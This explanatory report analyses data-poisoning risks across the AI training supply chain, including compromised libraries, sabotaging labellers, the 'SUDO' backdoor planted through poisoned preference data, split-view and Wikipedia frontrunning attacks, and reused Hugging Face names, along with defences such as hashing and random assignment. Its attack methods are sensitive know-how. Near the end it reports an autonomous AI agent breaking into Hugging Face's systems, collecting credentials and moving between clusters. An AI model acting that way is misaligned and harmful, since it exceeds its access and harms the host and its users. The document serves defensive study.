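LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were online for about 40 minutes. They searched for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials on any computer where they were installed. LiteLLM believes the attack started with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases.

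Mercor was one of the companies that installed the malware. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The group published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their AI projects. Mercor did not answer questions about the group's claims.

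Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other laboratories reconsidered theirs, according to a WIRED report relayed in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley*. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

In June, Mercor announced that its own investigation had found a "very limited" impact on customer information. It also said that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review, so Mercor's claim about the laboratories and Meta's statement can both be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

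There is public evidence that data was stolen, but none that it was altered. Social Media Today raised the possibility that the breach had compromised the data's integrity, but gave no examples of altered data. Mercor's June statement and its notice to experts describe access and downloads, but don't mention altered labels or a search for them.

Some stolen credentials let an intruder change files as well as copy them. An intruder who could edit a firm's central store of labels would resemble the flexible-set adversary, which reads every batch before choosing which ones to corrupt. A theorem that treats each worker as a source would then protect the developer only if the intruder changed a minority of the workers' batches.

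### One library, many firms

The theorems assume that honest sources are independent and that corrupt ones are a minority. Shared software threatens both assumptions. Suppose that 20 labelling firms each have a 5 percent chance of a break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in 90 million. Suppose instead that 12 of the firms use the same library, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of poisoning it and getting into all 12. Fewer firms suffer a break-in on average, but the chance of a corrupt majority is now 5 percent.

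Real attacks usually reach only some of a library's users. In the March attack on LiteLLM, for example, customers who ran the official container image were safe because it used fixed versions of its components. But an attack can spread quickly among other users. In October 2026, an attacker compromised LiteLLM again, using a key that the company had accidentally published in May and never revoked. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the malicious version had about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours.

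Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), who run LiteLLM, found that the October malware also loaded tools for running code remotely. Such tools could let an attacker change data as well as steal it. A developer that counts its labelling firms should therefore also ask which software they share.

### Careless workers and saboteurs

Bad labels can come from careless workers as well as attackers. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) describes crowdsourced data as very noisy, and a worker who clicks at random to save time adds to that noise without trying to change the model.

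Random clicking does much less harm than sabotage on the same scale. In the earlier email example, suppose careless workers supply 10 percent of the labels. Half of their guesses are right by chance, so only about 5 percent of all labels are wrong, and the same is true of the labels on invoices. A saboteur who supplies 10 percent of the labels and can choose which emails to label could label only invoices. If invoices are 17 percent of emails, the saboteur could mislabel 59 percent of them and reverse the majority.

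Some fraud falls between independent cheating and deliberate sabotage. If many workers save time by pasting their questions into the same chatbot, they will agree with one another and share the chatbot's mistakes. Their errors are not independent, even though none of them intends to sabotage the model. A developer who measures quality by agreement will rate them highly.

### When only the labels can be wrong

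An adversary can do much less damage when the developer supplies the items to be labelled. In the email example, three hostile suppliers defeated pooling by filling their deliveries with mislabelled invoices. If the developer instead gives each of 20 labelling firms 10,000 randomly chosen emails, each firm receives about 1,700 invoices. The three hostile firms can mislabel only about 5,100 of the 34,000 invoices, so most invoices still have the correct label even if the developer pools everything.

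Random assignment also makes honest firms more alike. They all see the same mix of emails, so they differ only in how their workers judge those emails. Every firm also sees some invoices, which prevents the dispute in Qiao's example, where the only two suppliers of invoices contradicted each other.

The limit of order ε/√n still applies to items on which honest people are nearly evenly split.

Attackers who can change only labels have a harder time planting a backdoor. Their trigger has to be something that already appears in the items, such as a product name, and random assignment sends some of those items to honest firms too. Random assignment gives less protection when the name is very rare, since one hostile firm might receive most of the few items that contain it.

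### Measuring workers by their agreement

If several workers label the same items, a developer can estimate each worker's error rate without knowing any of the correct labels. Suppose that there are two possible labels and that workers A, B and C make independent errors. For each worker, let c be 1 minus twice the error rate, so c is 1 for a perfect worker and 0 for one who guesses. For any two workers, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their c values. The developer can therefore find A's value from the three products:

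c_A² = (AB × AC) / BC

The middle column of the table has three separate workers with error rates of 5, 10 and 30 percent. In the last column, A is unchanged, but B and C are two accounts run by the worker with the 30 percent error rate, who submits the same labels from both.

| | Three separate workers | B and C are the same person |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 86% | 68% |
| A and C agree | 68% | 68% |
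| B and C agree | 66% | 100% |
| Estimated error of A | 5% | 32% |
| Estimated error of B | 10% | 0% |
| Estimated error of C | 30% | 0% |

The method recovers all three error rates exactly when the workers are separate. When some accounts are duplicates, it rates the careless worker as perfect and the careful one as wrong on about a third of the items.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model extends this idea to any number of workers and labels, and gives each worker a separate error rate for each true label. A common way to fit it is to start with a majority vote on each item and alternate between two steps:

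1. Estimate each worker's error rates by comparing that worker's labels with the current best guesses.
2. Update the guesses, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates.

If two labels are equally common and a worker mislabels each at a rate of e, the worker's vote has a weight of ln((1 − e)/e). The weight is 2.9 at an error rate of 5 percent, 0.85 at 30 percent and zero at 50 percent, so a worker who clicks at random has no influence. A crude saboteur who reverses 90 percent of the labels gets a weight of −2.2, so their votes count as evidence for the opposite label.

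A careful saboteur does much better. A worker who labels everything correctly except the 2 percent of items that mention a certain product gets a weight of 3.9, more than an honest worker with an error rate of 5 percent. The model therefore gives the saboteur extra influence on the items they mislabel.

Repeated labelling is also expensive. If workers independently get 30 percent of items wrong, a majority vote needs 31 workers per item to bring the error rate below 1 percent. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* argues that collecting labels first and learning afterwards leads to high costs or poor algorithms, and studies methods that do both at once. For example, a developer could train an early version of a classifier and then pay for extra votes only on the items that are hard for it to classify. The paper mainly covers tasks where some model in the class being considered labels everything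 correctly, which is unlikely for matters of taste, such as which of two answers is better.

### One person with many accounts

A theorem that treats accounts as sources is useful only to the extent that the developer knows who runs them. If 900 honest workers have one account each and one adversary has 100, the adversary is about 0.1 percent of the people but controls 10 percent of the accounts.

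If the developer assigns each item to five accounts at random, this adversary controls a majority on only about 0.8 percent of items. If accounts can choose their own items, the adversary can put three or more of its accounts on every item it targets. Random assignment therefore helps here too, unless one person controls most of the accounts.

Firms can look for duplicate accounts by checking identities and monitoring workers' computers, but these checks create sensitive records. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over the Mercor breach allege that it exposed facial biometric data, interview recordings and screenshots, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. They also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Teiss reports that Mercor denies the allegations.

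### When a plain average is better

A developer can't always assign items to firms at random. For example, only doctors may be qualified to label medical answers. When each firm labels a different kind of item, averaging the firms' gradients may work better than using a robust method.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* explains why. Let ζ now be the largest distance between one honest party's average gradient and the average across all honest parties. Let A be the largest distance that a party with false labels can be from the same honest average. The error below is the squared length of the gradient of the honest loss, which is zero at a minimum. Plain averaging has an error of order ε²A², while the trimmed mean's is at most of order

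ε²ζ²/(1 − 2ε)²

If all the firms label random samples of the same items, ζ is close to zero and the trimmed mean has the better guarantee. If each firm labels a single category, A and ζ are of the same order, at least for a standard linear classifier. Ignoring constants, with A = ζ = 1 and ε = 0.3, plain averaging has an error of 0.09, while the trimmed mean's guarantee is 0.56. With ε = 0.1, the figures are 0.010 and 0.016, so the choice matters little when few firms are hostile.

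The researchers tested this with ten parties, one of which had false labels. When they divided images of handwritten digits among the parties at random, plain averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust methods for a linear classifier. When each party held images of only one category, plain averaging was the most accurate method for both digits and small colour photographs. In that case, the party with false labels held the only images of its category, so no method could have learned that category properly.

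### Poisoned preference data

Workers who write their own prompts can do more than a label-only attacker. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an attack by such a worker on a public dataset from Anthropic. For each comparison in the dataset, one worker wrote the prompt and chose the less harmful of two answers. The simulated attacker adds the word "SUDO" to the end of harmful prompts and picks the more harmful answer, to plant a backdoor that makes the chatbot comply with harmful requests.

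Rando and Tramèr poisoned different shares of about 42,500 comparisons and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first two results in the table are for the reward model. Accuracy is how often it scores the safer answer higher when the trigger is present.

| Share poisoned | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 212 | Reward model's accuracy falls from 75% to 44% |
| 4% | About 1,700 | Reward model's accuracy falls to about 30% |
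| About 5% | About 2,100 | Backdoor survives reinforcement learning and reaches the chatbot |

The reward model stayed accurate when the trigger was absent, even with 10 percent of the data poisoned. The backdoor was harder to get into the chatbot than into the reward model because the attacker could not choose the chatbot's answers or score them during reinforcement learning. The attack needed less poison when training lasted longer or when it covered a single topic, such as murder. These results come from a dataset of one size, so they don't show whether poisoning a larger one would take the same share of examples or, as in the gibberish experiments, roughly the same number.

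If 20 firms had supplied equal parts of this dataset, one hostile firm would have supplied 5 percent of it, about enough to plant the backdoor in the chatbot. The 212 comparisons that damaged the reward model would have been only a tenth of that firm's delivery, and one or two workers might produce that many.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one worker write the prompt and another rank the answers. Suppose an attacker controls 5 percent of the accounts and writes 2,127 prompts with the trigger. If the developer sends each prompt to a random account for ranking, the attacker ranks only about 106. Honest workers rank the other 2,000 or so, which teaches the reward model to prefer the safer answer even when the trigger is present. If three random accounts ranked each prompt by majority vote, the attacker would control the result for about 15. But if the developer keeps each firm's prompts inside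 that firm, a hostile firm still controls both the writing and the ranking.

A dishonest ranker is hard to spot by disagreement alone. A reward model trained on clean data matched people's choices only 73 percent of the time, which Rando and Tramèr consider very strong for this task. If honest rankers also agree with one another 73 percent of the time, a ranker who reverses one choice in 20 agrees with them about 71 percent of the time. Over 500 shared comparisons, chance produces differences of about two percentage points, so this ranker would look normal.

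### How well each assumption holds

The table applies the model's six assumptions to labelling.

| Assumption | How well it fits labelling |
|---|---|
| The developer knows each label's source | Usually true of firms and accounts, but less certain of the people behind them |
| Most sources are honest | Plausible for a large pool of verified workers, but risky with two or three firms |
| Honest sources are independent | Doubtful, since firms may share workers, chatbots and software |
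| Honest sources are alike | Reasonable if the developer assigns items at random, but not if firms specialize |
| Corruption is all or nothing | Poor for firms, where a few bad workers in each would spread the corruption across all of them, and better for workers |
| A small average error is enough | Reasonable for an average rating, but not for preference data that might contain a trigger |

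## Does the model fit licensed datasets and mirrored copies?

The model fits neither case well. Licensed datasets usually differ too much for a buyer to check one against another. Mirrored copies should be identical, so a buyer can check that they match exactly and doesn't need statistics.

A licensed dataset is a collection, such as a newspaper's archive, whose owner sells the right to train on it. A mirror is a site that hosts a copy of someone else's dataset.

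### A few large suppliers

Much of the theory assumes far more suppliers than a buyer of licensed data has. Suppose a buyer wants to estimate how often each of s = 50,000 words occurs, and ε = 0.05. Chen and colleagues note that getting the error down to about ε/√n takes on the order of s/ε² batches, which is 20 million here. The buyer may have only 20 licensors.

Large deliveries make up for much of this gap, because ε/√n is tiny when n is large and the buyer can accept a larger error. If each of the 20 licensors supplies 10 million words, the sampling error is about √(s/(nN)), or 0.016. That is a thousand times ε/√n but still small. (Words in the same article are not independent draws, so the real error would be larger.)

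Twenty batches are too few for Jain and Orlitsky's filter, so the buyer needs a different kind of method. Each large batch is accurate enough for the buyer to compare it directly with the others. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Task | Method | Sources needed at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of 50,000 words | Any method with an error of about ε/√n | 20 million |
| Classifier with V = 100 | Jain and Orlitsky's general method | 40,000 |
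| Mean with 1,000 entries | Robust estimator applied to batch means | 20,000 |
| Classifier | Pairwise filter of Konstantinov and colleagues | Any number with an honest majority |
| Fair classifier | FLEA | Any number with an honest majority |
| Classifier | One vote per supplier | Any number, if the margin is wide enough |

Pairwise comparison would also work for word frequencies. A hostile licensor that passed it could add an error of about ε√(s/n), or 0.0035, which is well below the sampling error. Having only 20 suppliers therefore doesn't rule out a useful guarantee. The bigger problem is that the methods in the last three rows work well only when honest suppliers deliver similar data.

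### Data with nothing to compare it with

A buyer often pays for a licensed dataset because nobody else can supply it, so the buyer has no honest batch to check it against. Suppose a hospital group licenses its case notes, and 250 of them recommend an unsafe dose after an unusual phrase. The notes would look the same whether an intruder or the hospital's doctors wrote them, so no algorithm can determine who wrote them from the notes alone.

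Similar data from other licensors would help. With two licensors, the buyer can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, two honest licensors can outvote a hostile one, and with five, three can outvote two. But each extra archive of the same kind adds less new information for its price, so the buyer has little commercial reason to license five.

Licensors that sell different kinds of data can't do this for one another. If honest licensors' word distributions can be up to η = 0.3 from the target, Qiao and Valiant's lower bound implies that no method can guarantee an error below 0.3 in total variation distance. That is about 15 times the error from sampling and corruption in the example above.

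Such differences also let a hostile licensor replace many of its documents. If its honest data matched the target, it could replace 30 percent of them, or 300,000 in a delivery of a million, and be no further from the target than an honest licensor might be. If honest suppliers were identical, the limit in Jain and Orlitsky's proof would allow it to replace only about 7,200.

The target makes little sense for licensed datasets. A buyer that licenses datasets of newspapers and contracts wants a model that learns from both and has no use for an estimate of their average.

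Neither *AI Data Security* (US National Security Agency, CISA and other partners, 2025) nor *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) documents a poisoned licensed dataset. This is only weak evidence that nobody has poisoned one, because outsiders can't inspect licensed data and a company that found poison in its data would have little reason to announce it.

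A buyer can still check licensed data against records that the seller doesn't control, such as printed editions, library copies and old web archives. If an intruder has altered 250 of a million articles and the buyer compares a random 10,000 with the printed versions, the sample will include at least one altered article about 92 percent of the time. But if only a tenth of the archive exists elsewhere, an intruder who knows which tenth can leave it alone and alter the rest.

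### Identical copies need no statistics

A mirror should hold exactly what the publisher released, so the buyer can check it with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one letter of the file gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. The buyer computes the code for its copy and compares it with the publisher's.

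This check gives a much stronger guarantee than any in the batch model. It works even if 19 of 20 mirrors are hostile, and it detects one altered document as reliably as it detects a million.

The buyer must get the hash through a channel that the attacker can't change. If a mirror hosts both the file and its hash, an attacker who controls the mirror can replace both. A digital signature avoids this problem, because only someone with the publisher's private key can create a valid one.

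A matching hash shows that a copy is identical to the version the publisher hashed, but not that this version is clean. If an attacker alters the dataset before the publisher computes the hash, every identical copy contains the poisoned data and passes the check.

### When copies agree for the wrong reason

Without a hash from the publisher, a buyer can compare copies from several sites and choose the most common version, but that version may be altered even if every site is honest. Suppose one site copied a dataset in January, an attacker altered the original in March, and four other sites copied it in April. The altered version would win a majority vote by four to one.

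The theorems don't cover this case because they require honest sources to be independent. The four later copies all inherited the same change, so together they are no stronger evidence than one copy. The buyer would learn more from the copies' dates, since a copy from before the attack is clean.

An attacker can also make one dataset look like several, much as one person can run many accounts at a labelling firm. *DIPBox* (2026) offers auditors a set of tests for datasets regenerated from a protected one, at the level of single samples, sets of samples or the whole distribution. Each regenerated version would normally have a different hash, so hashes wouldn't reveal the common origin. The tests are meant to detect piracy, but a buyer could use similar ones to find out how many of its datasets are really separate.

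Honest archives overlap too. If two newspapers print the same story from a news agency, their agreement is no evidence that the story is sound. The NSA guidance recommends removing duplicates and near-duplicates because they can skew training. A buyer should also remove them before comparing suppliers.

### Split-view poisoning

Many large image datasets contain no images. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the publisher releases only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. The user may therefore receive different images from those the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning:

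1. The publisher releases its list of addresses and captions.
2. Some website owners let their domain names expire, before or after the release.
3. The attacker buys those domains and puts new images at the listed addresses.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in several of the affected datasets. Its shares and monthly download counts are minimum estimates.

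| Dataset | Images | Share for sale at $1,000 | Number of images | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |

To count the downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains listed in each dataset and logged the requests that reached them. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only error messages.

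They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025 percent of the dataset) without changing any captions. An image-recognition model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image 60 percent of the time. A similar attack made an image-safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit more than 90 percent of the time.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign of a real attack on CC-3M or LAION-400M, but for LAION-400M they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains whose images had changed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

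LAION-400M's images come from 5.6 million domains, so it has enough sources for the batch model and suits it better than licensed data in that respect. But the domains host very different images, and a domain name doesn't reliably identify a party. When a domain is sold, the recorded source stays the same even though someone else now controls it.

Hashes stop this attack if the publisher computes them from the original images and the user discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. Three other datasets released after the paper first came out (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) did not include hashes.

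Published hashes protect a dataset only if downloaders check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them.

Checking hashes can also discard much of a dataset. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes their cryptographic hashes just as an attack would. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's hash.

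### Frontrunning poisoning

Other datasets use periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to appear in a snapshot. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot reaches the page.

English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies its articles in a predictable order. An article copied seven hours into one snapshot should be copied about seven hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could predict the copying time of most articles to within about 30 minutes. About a third of reversals take longer than an hour, so many edits made shortly before the predicted time would still be there when the article is copied.

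"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles, and into 0.95 to 25.3 percent of articles in other languages. The researchers made no edits, and their estimates don't account for limits on how fast one person can edit or bans on suspicious accounts. A real attacker would probably reach fewer articles, but a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

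A hash doesn't protect against frontrunning, because the official snapshot itself contains the malicious edit and every mirror copies it. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Of the bad edits that editors eventually reverse, they catch about half within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a day's delay would leave about a fifth as many in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. These figures don't include edits that no editor ever notices.

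A buyer could also compare snapshots from different months and remove text that appears in only one of them. The attacker would then have to time edits to land in two snapshots, but the buyer would lose some legitimate text that editors had recently added or rewritten.

### Reused names and shared hosts

Dataset hosting sites have a problem similar to that of expired domains. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, had 810,087 dataset repositories in February 2026, according to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026). Developers usually request a file by account and repository name. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload new files at the old address.

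Moving a repository to another account didn't prevent this. Hugging Face redirected requests from the old address to the new one, but the redirect stopped working if the owner deleted the old account and someone else registered its name. Users then received that person's files, with no interruption to warn them.

Unit 42 used this method to run its own code on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared.

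Unit 42 tested models, not datasets. SecurityWeek's report on the finding notes that Hugging Face hosts both, and a dataset's address also includes an account name, so the same method might work for datasets. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) warns that standard checks don't cover attackers who imitate trusted names in dataset repositories and modify existing datasets. These sources show that the attack is possible, but none gives an example of someone using a reclaimed name to poison training data.

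Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific version of a repository by its commit identifier. Git, the system that stores the files, computes this identifier from the repository's contents and history, so it works much like a hash. For sensitive uses, Unit 42 suggests scanning the files and then keeping a private copy.

Mirrors on the same host also share its security. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to attack the system that processes uploads. According to Elastic, a security company, the intruder was an autonomous AI agent that gained the ability to run code, collected credentials and moved between clusters of machines. The intruder used the dataset to break in, not to poison a model. But an intruder who could change stored files might alter many copies at once, and a buyer comparing copies from several accounts on that host would find no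 differences.

Records of who used which dataset are sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1 percent of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face listed their training datasets. Of the 3,338 datasets it examined, 34.7 percent had no README file and 96.5 percent had no licence file. If someone discovered poison in a popular dataset, these records would identify only a few of the affected models.

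### What official guidance recommends

Agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the May 2025 guidance. It is mainly for organizations that use AI in their operations, but much of the advice also applies to companies that train models.

They recommend keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it has changed. The publisher should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, publishers should attach a hash to each item, and users should discard any item that doesn't match its hash. If a stored dataset fails its certificate check before a training run, the user should stop the run and audit the data.

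Signed hashes are useful for checking mirrors, and they can help with licensed archives too. If a newspaper had signed a hash of each article on the day of publication, a buyer could detect articles that an intruder changed years later.

The guidance also urges buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their systems are "free from known compromised data". Such a certificate is weak evidence that the data are clean, because a supplier may not know about a compromise or may lie about it. It might still help the buyer recover its losses afterwards.

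Web-crawled data have no original version to hash, so the guidance recommends looking for consensus. For example, a developer might trust a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. This is close to the batch model, with websites as the sources. If domains cost $10 each, requiring a match on ten sites raises the cost of planting a false caption from $10 to $100. But the same ten domains could host thousands of false captions, and the rule discards every honestly captioned image that appears on only one site.

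The recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers a few poisoned examples looks less reliable given Souly and colleagues' later results on backdoors.

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) recommends matching each kind of data to existing security practices and identifying the risks that need new ones. Hashes and signatures already address most of the risks of a mirrored copy, but no existing practice can show that the seller of a licensed dataset is honest when nobody else has the data.

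### Both cases against the model's assumptions

| Assumption | Licensed datasets | Mirrored copies |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows each sample's source | Usually true of the licensor, but less certain of the authors behind it | True of the site's name, but the name may have a new owner |
| Most sources are honest | Of no use when only one licensor has the data | Unnecessary with a hash from the publisher, and not enough without one |
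| Honest sources are independent | Plausible for separate archives, unless they share material | False, because every copy comes from the same original |
| Honest sources are alike | Poor, since licensors sell different kinds of data | Exactly true, since faithful copies are identical |
| Corruption is all or nothing | Poor, since an intruder may alter only a few documents | Unnecessary with a hash, which detects any change |
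| A small average error is enough | Not if a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor | Unnecessary with a hash, because a copy either matches or doesn't |
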